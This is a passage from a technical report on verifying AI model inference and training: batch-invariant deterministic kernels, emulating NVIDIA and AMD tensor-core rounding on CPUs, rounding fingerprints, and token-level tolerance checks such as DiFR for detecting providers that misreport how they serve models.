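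Long prompts cause a similar problem because engines process them in chunks. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts, with a chunk limit of 8,192 tokens and attention computed in fixed parts of 2,048 tokens. A full first chunk would hold the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, cutting the second prompt's second part after 144 tokens. SGLang's deterministic mode instead cuts the prompt at a multiple of 2,048 tokens.

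### What the cost figures measure

Estimates of the overhead of repeatable kernels range from a few percent to a factor of ten, largely because they measure different things. After Thinking Machines and LMSYS published their figures, *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) and *DETENT* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported new tests. The table shows each overhead relative to the ordinary, non-deterministic software.

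| Cost | What it measures | Test |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% less throughput | Matrix multiplication alone | Thinking Machines, against NVIDIA's cuBLAS |
| 63% less throughput | Matrix multiplication alone | Gond and colleagues, with Thinking Machines' kernel on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model |
| 61.5% more time | All of vLLM with early batch-invariant kernels | Thinking Machines, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens, 8 billion parameters, one GPU |
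| 34.35% more time | All of SGLang in deterministic mode | LMSYS, average of six tests with 256 requests each, 8 billion parameters, one H200 |
| 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency | SGLang's deterministic mode, per output token | Xin and colleagues, models of 30 and 70 billion parameters, four H100s |
| 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, per output token | Same |
| 1.01 to 1.22 times the latency | Detent, per output token | Same |

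The two figures for matrix multiplication differ because cuBLAS uses newer hardware features that Thinking Machines' simple kernel lacks, and how much these features help depends on the GPU and the size of the matrices. The 61.5 percent slowdown is the increase from 26 seconds to 42. An earlier version took 55 seconds, and much of the remaining slowdown came from an attention kernel that had not yet been optimized. SGLang's 34 percent slowdown is smaller, but LMSYS measured it on longer answers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. LMSYS called the deterministic mode "significantly slower" and recommended it mainly for debugging.

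The largest ratios partly reflect overload. Xin and colleagues sent every system the same stream of requests, sometimes at the highest rate the ordinary engine could handle. At that rate, a slower engine builds up a queue, and each request's latency includes its waiting time. They also tested each system at 67 to 100 percent of its own maximum throughput, where queues did not build up. In two of these comparisons, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

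### Fixing only the choice of kernel

The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang are slow because they use a single conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant on their own. The batch affects the result because the engine uses it to select a kernel and its settings. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, splits the cache into a number of parts that depends on the batch. In mixture-of-experts layers, where each token passes through a few of many subnetworks called experts, the engine looks up settings by the number of tokens in the batch. It also uses the amount of data in the batch to decide how to add up results across GPUs.

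A developer could test which settings give the same bits, but Xin and colleagues estimate that measuring the 18,472 possible configurations of the attention kernel would take four GPUs almost five days. Developers can't tell from the source code which settings will match, either. For Qwen3-30B, 18 different settings for the expert layers all agreed bit for bit with the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. In another case, two tile widths for attention disagreed on 31 of 32 output probabilities.

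Detent holds constant whatever the selection code reads from the batch. It represents this code as a graph of values leading from the inputs to the final choices. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the graph has 8,076 values and 26 final choices, three of which depend on the batch. A solver then looks for the smallest set of values to hold constant so that every path from the batch to a choice is blocked. This is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve. The Llama model requires six constants in all, and the Qwen model requires nine.

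A tuning program takes about 10 to 20 minutes to pick the fastest constants for the expected traffic. It can tune each type of kernel separately because the GPU runs them one after another and their times add up. On the Qwen model, tuning them separately reduced 1.6 million combinations to 3,020, and the program had to measure only 76 of those.

Xin and colleagues tested Detent by placing a request in different batches, moving it within a batch and changing how much of its prompt came from the cache. Detent gave the same bits in all 26 tests on both models, while SGLang with its standard settings failed nine on Llama and five on Qwen. Detent was as accurate as SGLang's deterministic mode on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With SGLang's standard settings, changing the load altered Qwen's text on 790 of these problems and its final answer on 33.

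The constants suit only the traffic for which Detent tuned them. When the Qwen model handled long documents, processing took 4.17 times as long with constants tuned for chat as with the best constants. A prover with changing traffic would therefore want to retune. New constants can change the order of addition, so the prover would have to record which constants it used and when. This record would be much shorter than the one Cankaya's method requires, which includes the batch size at every forward pass.

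### Fixing the shape of the batch

A developer can also keep the standard kernels and control the batches. Most standard kernels are position-invariant, meaning that a request's place in the batch does not affect its result if the batch size is fixed. LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, uses this property to check its own output during generation.

LLM-42 first processes each prompt separately from other requests, so the first output token, T0, is repeatable. It then generates a few more tokens, say three, at full speed in ordinary, changing batches. A checking pass feeds T0 and the three candidates through the model together, in a batch of fixed size, and computes the token that should follow each one. If all the candidates match, LLM-42 releases them along with a fourth token from the pass. If the second candidate is wrong, LLM-42 keeps the first, replaces the second with the token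 from the pass, discards the third and continues from there. Every pass therefore yields at least one new token. The pass also overwrites the KV cache, because two runs can choose the same token and still leave slightly different numbers in the cache.

Checking more tokens at once uses the GPU more efficiently but wastes more work when a mismatch occurs. Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 recomputed 6.8 percent of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46 percent when it checked 256. They therefore check short stretches from several requests in the same pass.

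The method's main advantage is that it slows only the requests that need repeatable output. When one of 11 requests had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 for SGLang in ordinary mode and 415 in deterministic mode, which slows all 11. This is useful for a developer's own tests but less useful in an audit, because a verifier that samples records afterwards needs every answer to be repeatable. Otherwise, the prover would know in advance which answers it could falsify without risk. Xin and colleagues found that their adaptation of LLM-42 had 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's latency when every request had to be repeatable.

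*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no checking pass. It also processes each prompt alone, and during generation it pads the batch with dummy entries up to the maximum number of requests. In a test with 32 requests, one step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 for standard kernels and 88.4 for batch-invariant ones. A verifier would need to know the padded batch size, which is the same throughout the deployment.

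### Testing and proving determinism

A test shows that a system is repeatable only in the cases that someone thought to include. Zhao and colleagues also give a proof by induction for their system, which relies on the kernels being position-invariant. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define the property formally and prove it for an engine of their own, including its kernels. They fix a configuration, which consists of the model's weights, the number formats and everything in the hardware and software that affects values. For a request r in an execution T, they write view_r(T) for the sequence of its outputs. Each output consists of the chosen token and the logits, the scores that the model gave to every possible token. An engine is deterministic if, for any two executions T₁ and T₂ and any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

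view_r₁(T₁) ≼ view_r₂(T₂) or view_r₂(T₂) ≼ view_r₁(T₁),

where ≼ means "is an initial part of". The two outputs must agree bit for bit at every position that both executions reach. The definition never mentions batches, so it also covers prompt chunks, reuse of the cache and any other choice that the engine makes.

Qin and colleagues compared 784 pairs of logits for each engine and model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the logits matched in every pair, both with vLLM's batch-invariant mode and with SGLang's deterministic mode using FlashAttention-3. On Gemma3-4B, both modes produced mismatches in every category of test. With FlashAttention-3, vLLM's mode produced matching logits in only 193 of 296 pairs from different batches and in none of the 90 pairs from prompts cut into different chunks. Many of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Whether FlashAttention-3 enforces that window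 depends on the longest text in the batch, and this affects how it divides the work. Xin and colleagues found both modes batch-invariant in tests on Llama and Qwen models. A prover and a verifier therefore have to test a mode with the model in question instead of relying on the mode's name.

One of these tests matters especially for how much computation verification takes. A model writes an answer one token at a time, but a verifier that already has the answer can check every position in a single parallel pass. Gond and colleagues estimate that such a pass is 10 to 100 times more efficient than writing the answer. It gives the same bits only if the engine adds numbers in the same order as it did when writing. SGLang's deterministic mode with another attention kernel, written in Triton, failed this test even on Llama, matching only 3 of 384 pairs.

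Vosti, the engine that Qin and colleagues built, matched every pair on seven models. Its proof has two parts. The first part, on the engine, shows that every entry in the KV cache equals what a fresh computation on the same tokens would give. It follows by induction over the engine's steps that the logits depend only on the request's own tokens. In the second part, on the kernels, an analysis program compares a request's row in a batch with the same row processed alone and proves that both go through the same operations in the same order.

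Vosti's proof of determinism is about 65,000 lines long, for a 14,000-line program. It assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly and that no infinite values appear in attention. Vosti runs on only one GPU, which rules out the largest models, and it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Determinism doesn't mean that the answers are right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition, so a verifier still has to check that the engine runs the declared model. But a prover that uses an engine with such a proof can't blame a mismatch on server load.

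Xin and colleagues report that EigenAI, a system Alves and colleagues presented in 2026, already audits inference by re-execution. When inference is deterministic, such a service can test whether two outputs are identical, and a single honest rerun is enough to expose a false answer. The rerun needs the same type of GPU and the same software, unless the verifier can reproduce the original GPU's rounding on other hardware.

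### DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the most detailed account of repeatable kernels in a very large model. The model, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek wanted results to match bit for bit across pre-training, post-training and serving, so it wrote batch-invariant, deterministic kernels for all three.

DeepSeek gave up split-KV for attention during text generation and normally assigns each text to a single processor block. This leaves blocks idle when the number of texts isn't a multiple of the number of blocks. On a GPU with 100 blocks, for example, 130 texts would fill every block once and then leave 70 idle while the last 30 finish. DeepSeek therefore wrote a second kernel that spreads each of these last texts over several blocks. It adds in exactly the same order as the first, so the engine can use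 either without changing any bits of the result. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no figure.

It also replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own library, DeepGEMM, because cuBLAS does not guarantee batch invariance. It abandoned split-K in most cases and reports that other optimizations let its matrix multiplication match or exceed split-K's speed in most important cases. One component multiplies by a matrix that gives only 24 outputs, too few to keep the GPU busy at small batch sizes without splitting the sums. For this component, the kernel stores each partial sum separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

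Training is harder to make repeatable because the backward pass, which computes the gradients, normally uses atomic addition. In attention, many blocks contribute to the gradient of the same earlier token. DeepSeek gives each block its own buffer, then adds up the buffers in a fixed order. In the expert layers, several GPUs send data to the same buffer on another GPU, and each item's position depends on when it arrives. DeepSeek has each GPU compute the order of its tokens beforehand and reserves a separate area of the buffer for each sender, so arrival times no longer affect the order of addition.

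DeepSeek deliberately uses randomness in one step, where it stochastically rounds the gradients of the expert layers to BF16 to halve the traffic between GPUs. For example, with three significant decimal digits, ordinary rounding always turns 1004 into 1000, while stochastic rounding gives 1010 with a probability of 40 percent and 1000 otherwise, so the average over many roundings approaches 1004. The GPUs then exchange the rounded gradients, and each adds up its share in FP32.

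To replay this step, a verifier would have to draw the same random number for each gradient entry as the original run did. It would need the random number generator, its seed or its state at the checkpoint, and the rule that assigns numbers to entries. DeepSeek's description of the step includes none of these. Without them, an honest replay would probably differ from the original after the first update, even if the kernels fix the order of addition.

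The verifier would also need a record of interventions during training. When the loss suddenly rose, DeepSeek's software went back a short way and temporarily used slightly older weights to choose the experts for each token. An ordinary checkpoint contains only the current weights, so to replay a segment that starts in this mode, the verifier would also need the older weights or the saved routing decisions. The kernels also do not produce identical results across different makes of processor. The OPEN-1B run needed its own library for that.

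### Why developers want repeatable runs

DeepSeek built these kernels for its own debugging, not for outside verifiers. It wanted exact reruns so it could find hardware and software faults and trace sudden rises in the loss to their numerical causes.

Reinforcement learning provides another reason to use repeatable kernels. The model generates answers, called rollouts, and a training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the rollouts with a fast serving engine and compute the updates with separate training software. The two programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Many training methods assume that the model being trained generated the rollouts, and the mismatch breaks this assumption.

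Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and its reward collapsed partway through, just as the gap between the two sets of probabilities suddenly widened. Training stayed stable when the engine and the training program produced identical bits, and also when Thinking Machines instead applied a standard correction for the mismatch.

Xin and colleagues saw a similar collapse with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. With standard kernels, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2 to 8.5 percent. When the engine and the training program both used Detent's kernels and constants, their probabilities matched exactly through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843, but each token took 1.18 times as long. The comparison used only one run of each kind, and they took the recipe from earlier work that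 had already reported a collapse in BF16.

Repeatable rollouts would also help a verifier, because in reinforcement learning the model produces much of its own training data. With the checkpoint, prompts and random seeds, a verifier could regenerate this data and compare it with the prover's. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 rollouts on each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, while varying the batches and the use of the cache. Every rollout matched bit for bit, including when they fed the finished text through the model in one pass. SGLang's deterministic mode was less reliable, because its seeded rollouts changed whenever another request in the batch used certain other sampling settings.

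LMSYS made the whole training process repeatable by combining SGLang's deterministic mode with deterministic settings in the training software. Two separate training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves.

Rollouts in which the model uses tools also depend on what the tools return, and no kernel can make that repeatable. DeepSeek logs every command and its result so that an interrupted session can resume without rerunning them. It also saves each token as the model generates it, because restarting interrupted answers would bias training towards short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek notes that deterministic kernels and a fixed seed would also prevent this bias, but that regenerating the lost tokens would be less efficient than saving them. A verifier would need much the same logs to replay this part of training.

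## Emulating a GPU's rounding to recheck model outputs

Repeatable kernels require the prover to change its software. A verifier can avoid this by reproducing the rounding of the prover's ordinary kernels. The simplest way is to rerun the work on the same type of GPU with the same software. A verifier without that GPU can use an emulator, a program that carries out the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor (CPU), including every step at which the GPU drops digits. Writing an emulator requires knowing exactly how the GPU adds numbers, which manufacturers don't publish.

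### How a tensor core adds

Tensor cores do not follow the floating-point standard. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, and Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked out the hardware's actual rules by experiment. They fed it both random and specially chosen numbers, compared its outputs with those of a software model, and corrected the model until every bit matched.

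A tensor core adds a block of products to a running total in a single operation:

1. It multiplies each pair of inputs exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and the running total, and shifts all the other numbers to that scale.
3. It keeps a fixed number of bits after the binary point and cuts off the rest without rounding.
4. It adds what remains as integers, so the order within the block makes no difference.
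5. It converts the sum to FP32, again cutting off surplus bits, and uses the result as the running total for the next block.

The order of the blocks still matters because each new running total can change the largest exponent, which determines which bits the next block loses.

NVIDIA has changed the size of the blocks and the number of bits over the years, as Khattak and Mikaitis's measurements show.

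| GPU | Products per block, 16-bit inputs | Bits kept after the point, 16-bit inputs | Bits kept after the point, FP8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | No FP8 |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | No FP8 |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 25 |

The H100's 13 bits apply to its native instruction for FP8, an 8-bit format. Another instruction on the same chip first converts FP8 inputs to FP16 and adds them by different rules. Knowing the GPU and the number format is therefore not always enough to determine the arithmetic.

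Two equal products can lead to different sums because the tensor core does not rescale a product before aligning it. On a V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products of 2⁻²³ to a product of 2.25. The result was 2.25 + 2⁻²², which is correct, when the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, but only 2.25 when it came from 1 × 2.25. The input 2.25 has a higher exponent than 1.5, so the alignment shifted the small products past the last bit the tensor core keeps.

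Two GPU generations can produce different results from the same inputs because they keep different numbers of bits. Badash and colleagues, who built the emulator Hawkeye, give the example of the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001). The four products are 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001, and the largest exponent is 15. With 24 bits after the binary point, the smallest amount kept is 2¹⁵ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 becomes 0, the large products cancel, and the result is 0. With 25 bits, the smallest amount kept is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Each 0.001 then contributes 2⁻¹⁰, and the result is about 0.00195.

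Badash and colleagues report 0 on an L40S, as the 24-bit rule predicts, and 0.0020 on an A100. The A100 figure conflicts with their own tests, which found 24 bits on Ampere, the A100's generation, and with Khattak and Mikaitis's finding that the two GPUs treat FP16 inputs identically. By these rules, an A100 should also return 0, and an H100 should return the value that rounds to 0.0020. The A100 figure may come from a different GPU, or from a kernel that adds in another way. The mechanism is real, but the L40S and the A100 are probably a poor example of it.

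### Hawkeye's tests

Hawkeye, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026, recovers these rules with a series of small tests. Each uses an instruction that multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices and adds a third, so every output is one entry of the third matrix plus 16 products. Each test's inputs are chosen so that the output reveals one property of the hardware.

Hawkeye finds the order of addition by testing different groups of terms. It gives the terms in a group values of about a million that cancel to zero, and gives all the other terms values of about a millionth. It then repeats the sum with the group set to zero. If the two results match in every bit, the hardware must have finished adding the group before it added the other terms, because otherwise some of the small values would have been lost to rounding alongside the large ones. On Ampere, the only group that passed was the running total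 and the first eight products, so the hardware adds those first and the other eight afterwards. On Hopper, the H100's generation, the hardware adds all 16 products at once.

Hawkeye tests internal precision by adding 1, −1 and a small power of two, whose exact sum is the small number. It keeps halving the small number until the GPU returns zero instead. Ampere preserved 2⁻²⁴ but lost 2⁻²⁵, while Hopper kept one more bit.

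The test for the rounding mode uses the same cancellation. Here u is 2⁻²⁴, the smallest step that Ampere keeps next to 1. Third terms of 0.5u and −0.5u both gave 0, so the hardware neither always rounds up nor always rounds down. A term of 1.5u gave u, whereas rounding to the nearest value, with ties going to even, would have given 2u. A term of 0.75u gave 0, although u is nearer. Only cutting off the extra bits fits all four results.

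Badash and colleagues implemented the recovered rules in a simulator that runs on a CPU. Its results matched the hardware's bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices, and on products of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The tests covered three GPU generations (Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace, which includes the L40S) and the formats FP16, BF16 and FP8.

Such tests can still miss rare cases. Sixteen pairs of 8-bit inputs allow about 10⁷⁷ combinations, and Khattak and Mikaitis tried ten million. After a user reported that their model did not match real GPUs, they found an undocumented rule for BF16 products below about 10⁻³⁸. A verifier whose emulator lacked this rule could accuse an honest prover of cheating.

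### Emulating a whole model

Hawkeye reproduces matrix multiplication, and its developers left whole models for future work. In June 2026, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published an emulator that covers the rest of a forward pass.

The emulator relies on Cankaya's finding that unmodified inference software produces identical results when rerun under fixed conditions. He tested Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, typically on prompts of 10,000 tokens. When he compared text generation under different conditions, he fed every run the same tokens so that an early difference could not change the rest of the text. Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose weights are compressed to integers, and one version of Qwen 3 8B still varied from run to run. No emulator can reproduce a kernel that uses atomic additions, because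 nobody records the order in which the additions happen.

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation, but the emulator also has to reproduce several smaller sources of rounding. The circuits that GPUs use for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots can be off by up to two units in the last digit. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through these circuits once and stored the outputs, so the verifier needs no GPU afterwards. The table for exponentials takes up 4 gigabytes. The emulator also rounds values to BF16 wherever the GPU would write them to memory. In one step of attention, NVIDIA's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition that come from different functions, so the emulator rounds once there instead of twice.

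Emulation also requires knowing which kernel the prover's software picked. Cankaya first wrote the emulator for CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library with public source code, but PyTorch normally uses the closed library cuBLAS. With an input of 256 tokens on an L40 GPU, the two libraries produced different results for 71 percent of the values at one step, usually by one or two units in the last digit. Cankaya found no pattern in how cuBLAS chooses kernels, so he queried the library for the kernel it would use for each matrix shape and recorded the results. Four orders of addition covered all the kernels he recorded.

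He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each of its layers consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For the feed-forward block, every intermediate value from the emulator matched the GPU's on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the attention block, he compared 71 million values from a 4,000-token input on an A100 and found no differences. The emulator also reproduced a forward pass through all 36 layers on an A100, but only for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. For inputs as long as typical requests, the evidence comes only from tests of single blocks.

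### What the emulator leaves out

Cankaya's emulator works only for inference with dense models on NVIDIA GPUs, and it fails on some of NVIDIA's proprietary kernels. Later work has eased two of these limitations.

AMD's equivalents of tensor cores add by quite different rules from NVIDIA's. *MMA-Sim* covered two AMD generations, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends that coverage. The first generation in AMD's CDNA series behaves like a Kulisch accumulator and rounds only once, at the end. The second adds products in pairs. The third aligns them to a common exponent, much as NVIDIA does, but Xie and colleagues found that it rounds down in places where NVIDIA rounds towards zero. These models reproduce single instructions, so an emulator for a whole language model on AMD chips would also need AMD's tables for exponentials and its rules for choosing kernels.

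The proprietary kernels belong to a family called nvjet, which cuBLAS sometimes uses on Hopper GPUs for short inputs. With 100 tokens on an H100, 37.9 percent of the values at one step differed from the emulator's. Yang and colleagues have since recovered cuBLAS's order of addition, including that of nvjet kernels, without access to the source code. They place 1024, −1024 and the tiny number 2⁻¹⁵ in a row of zeros. If the library adds the tiny number to 1024 before the large numbers cancel, the tiny number is lost to rounding and the output is 0. If the tiny number is in a different part of the sum, the output is 2⁻¹⁵. By moving the large pair along a row of 576 entries, they found that cuBLAS had split the sum into three parts of 192.

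Yang and colleagues rebuilt the cuBLAS kernels in the language Triton and compared the two versions on 110,813 random matrix shapes in FP16, using a GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU. The results matched in every bit for all but 60 shapes. Those 60 mismatches came from a bug in cuBLAS, which leaves the last few terms out of some long sums. For example, it returned 8,640 as the sum of 8,648 ones. The same bug caused every mismatch on the H100. An emulator would have to reproduce the bug, or the verifier would reject an honest prover. The Triton kernels run on GPUs, so they do not replace a CPU emulator, but a programmer could build the recovered orders of addition into one. Yang and colleagues give only a theoretical description for attention.

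The restriction to dense models is more serious, because most frontier models use mixture-of-experts layers. Cankaya read the code for these layers in a Qwen model and found no type of arithmetic that his emulator lacks. For example, choosing the experts for a token means sorting numbers, which involves no rounding. However, he has not extended the emulator to these layers.

Training is even harder to emulate because the backward pass in FlashAttention-3 uses atomic additions in some configurations on Hopper GPUs, and so do common kernels for the gradients of normalization layers. A prover that uses these kernels would have to switch to deterministic versions before anyone could emulate its training, so emulation would lose the advantage of leaving the prover's software unchanged.

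### What emulation would cost

Cankaya estimates the work of rechecking a sample with a standard approximation. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so k sequences of T tokens through a model that uses N parameters per token take

operations = 2 · N · k · T.

He assumes a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, the average at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. His sample of 3,200 requests then takes

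2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

If the verifier spreads this work over a day, it must perform 44 trillion operations per second. A large AMD server processor peaks at 27 trillion, so three are enough if each sustains 60 percent of that. The sample amounts to about 0.001 percent of the computation behind OpenRouter's daily traffic of 2 trillion tokens.

Cankaya's upper estimate of 275 processors is for a much larger job, with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, and assumes that the processors run at peak speed. At 60 percent of peak speed, which he uses for the lower estimate, the job would need about 457. Both estimates leave out a part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. In a model whose internal vectors have 7,168 entries, that part requires as much computation as the feed-forward layers at about 21,500 tokens, so the omission matters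 for requests of 100,000 tokens.

These figures cover ordinary arithmetic. Cankaya expects that copying the GPU's order of addition and its rounding would multiply the work by at least ten. A factor of ten gives about 30 processors for the small job and 4,600 for the large one at the same 60 percent. That factor is an assumption, and existing code is much slower. Hawkeye's simulator took 50.8 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro processor, or about 2.7 billion operations per second. At that speed, the sample of 3,200 requests would occupy about 16,000 such processors for a day. Badash and colleagues had not optimized the code and suggest moving it to a GPU, where integer arithmetic would give the same bits. Unless the verifier owns the prover's type of GPU, the computing power needed for a bit-exact check therefore depends mainly on how fast someone can make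 the emulator.

An emulator could have an advantage over a GPU rerun for dense models, because the verifier should be able to emulate one request without the rest of its batch. The contents of the other requests do not affect that request's bits, so the verifier would only have to use the order of addition for the declared batch size. It could then draw its 3,200 requests independently instead of in whole batches, and grouping false records in the same batches would not help a prover avoid detection.

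### Rounding errors as a fingerprint

Rounding errors that the verifier can reproduce exactly are evidence of how the prover ran the model. Cankaya proposes hashing a single set of values late in the computation, such as the last layer's output for the last token of a long text, so that the prover does not have to store every intermediate value. Almost any change in earlier rounding alters this hash. The verifier computes the hash for the declared GPU, software and batch size, and a mismatch shows that some part of the declaration is false. The verifier can then try other configurations to see which one produces the prover's hash.

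The fingerprint identifies groups of GPUs rather than single products. Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPUs with the same 1,134-token prompt. Two versions of the A100 gave identical bits to each other, and two versions of the H100 gave identical bits to the H200. The A100, A40, L40S and H100 all differed from one another. Since the A100 and the L40S add FP16 products in the same way, the difference between them must come from other parts of the computation, perhaps the choice of kernels.

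Detecting the finer signals requires exact reproduction. Cankaya also tested what a verifier could learn without an emulator by replaying A100 runs on an H100, or the reverse. He calculated the ratio of the difference caused by a false declaration to the difference caused by the change of GPU alone. A ratio near 1 means the false declaration is undetectable.

| What differed from the declaration | Ratio when reading the prompt | Ratio when generating text |
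|---|---|---|
| Compression format of the weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention software | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Decompression kernel | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs that share each layer | 0.90 | Not reported |

Batch size is the most useful of these signals for finding hidden requests, but also one of the weakest. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave the same bits. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting how the model processed the prompt, because the software used the same kernels for every batch. OpenRouter's average prompt has 5,400 tokens, so for many requests only the generated text would carry the signal. The verifier must also reproduce generation token by token, because Cankaya could not detect the batch size, even on the same type of GPU, when feeding the finished text through the model in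 one parallel pass.

Batch-invariant kernels, such as DeepSeek-V4's, give the same output at any batch size, so the verifier must find hidden requests by means other than rounding differences. Cankaya suggests that a verifier could require the prover to use kernels whose output does depend on batch size.

A determined prover might be able to forge the fingerprint. Yang and colleagues' Triton kernels return the same bits as cuBLAS, so matching bits do not prove that the prover ran the declared library. A prover could similarly write a kernel that processes nine requests but adds each one's numbers in the order cuBLAS uses for eight. The declared outputs would pass a bit-exact check. Writing such kernels for a whole model would take considerable work, and slower kernels would use up some of the computing time the prover hoped to hide. For larger multiplications, Yang and colleagues' kernels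 run at 56 to 93 percent of cuBLAS's speed.

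## Checking model outputs within a tolerance

An emulator or a matching GPU helps only if the verifier knows which hardware and software produced an answer. A customer who buys access to an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) usually sees only text. Many companies may serve that model, each with its own program. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared the outputs of different serving programs with those of Hugging Face Transformers. It found that they diverged, and that they did so much earlier on difficult tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

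Mixed hardware causes the same problem even when the software is known. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs. Between an A100 and an H100, the logits differed by about 10⁻⁷, which is enough to change every hash. *EigenAI* therefore suggests a separate pool of verifiers for each type of GPU.

Customers have good reason to compare the companies that serve a model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tests that Moonshot now publishes for these providers. The tests mostly compare benchmark scores, and a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Benchmark scores are a coarse measure, since Yuan and colleagues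 saw rounding alone move one model's accuracy on a set of 30 problems by several points.

### Scoring each token

In *DiFR* (short for "divergence from reference"), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose a tolerance check that works on individual tokens. The prover serves the model with its ordinary software, and the verifier needs the model's weights, the prompt, the output, the sampling settings and the random seed.

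Serving programs such as vLLM choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's logit and taking the candidate with the largest sum. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which gives each candidate the probability that the model assigned to it. The seed fixes these numbers, so a prover and a verifier who use the same seed can choose different tokens only if their logits differ.

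The verifier feeds the prompt and the prover's whole output through the model in a single pass rather than generating its own answer. This typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. At each position, the verifier computes which token it would have drawn after the prover's preceding text. One differing token therefore can't make later tokens diverge, the way it does when two programs generate separate answers. The verifier usually agrees with more than 98 percent of an honest prover's tokens.

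Let v be the verifier's token and c the one the prover claims. With logits ℓ, random numbers g and temperature T, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts, the score is

s = (ℓ_v + T · g_v) − (ℓ_c + T · g_c).

Suppose a text begins "The sky is", there are three candidates for the next word, and the temperature is 1.

| Candidate | Verifier's logit | Random number from the seed | Sum | Score if the prover claims this token |
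|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| grey | 2.50 | 0.68 | 3.18 | 0.02 |
| clear | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 2.60 |

The verifier would draw "blue". An honest prover whose GPU computed a logit of 2.53 for "grey" would get a sum of 3.21 and choose "grey", so a score of 0.02 is not suspicious. Rounding very rarely explains a score of 2.60. On Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9 percent of the tokens from honest runs scored 0.15 or less. *MarginGate* (2026) independently supports this kind of score. It found that changing the batch seldom flips a token in BF16, and that flips tend to occur where the leading candidates are nearly tied.

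Knowing the seed makes the check much stricter. The model gives "clear" a probability of about 8 percent, so a verifier that didn't know the seed would have to accept it as a plausible choice.

Some programs discard unlikely candidate tokens before sampling one. If the verifier's settings would have discarded the claimed token, that token's score is infinite, so the verifier caps all scores to keep a few outliers from dominating the average. A single token is weak evidence because a prover running a cheaper model might have chosen the same one. The verifier therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs on trusted machines.

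At temperature zero, the random numbers drop out of the formula, so the verifier needs no seed. A customer can therefore check an open model without the provider's help. However, a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the provider to let it set or learn the seed of each request. The conference version of *DiFR* points out that if the seeds are recorded, a verifier can check any logged request afterwards.

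### Comparing compressed activations

Two models can choose the same token and still have computed quite different numbers on the way. The second method of Karvonen and colleagues, Activation-DiFR, compares these internal values, called activations. For one token they form a vector a of at least 4,096 numbers in most current models, too many to send with every answer. The prover and the verifier therefore use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P with only a few rows, perhaps eight. The prover sends the short vector f = Pa as a fingerprint. The verifier computes its own fingerprint f′ and measures the distance between the two,

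d = ‖f − f′‖.

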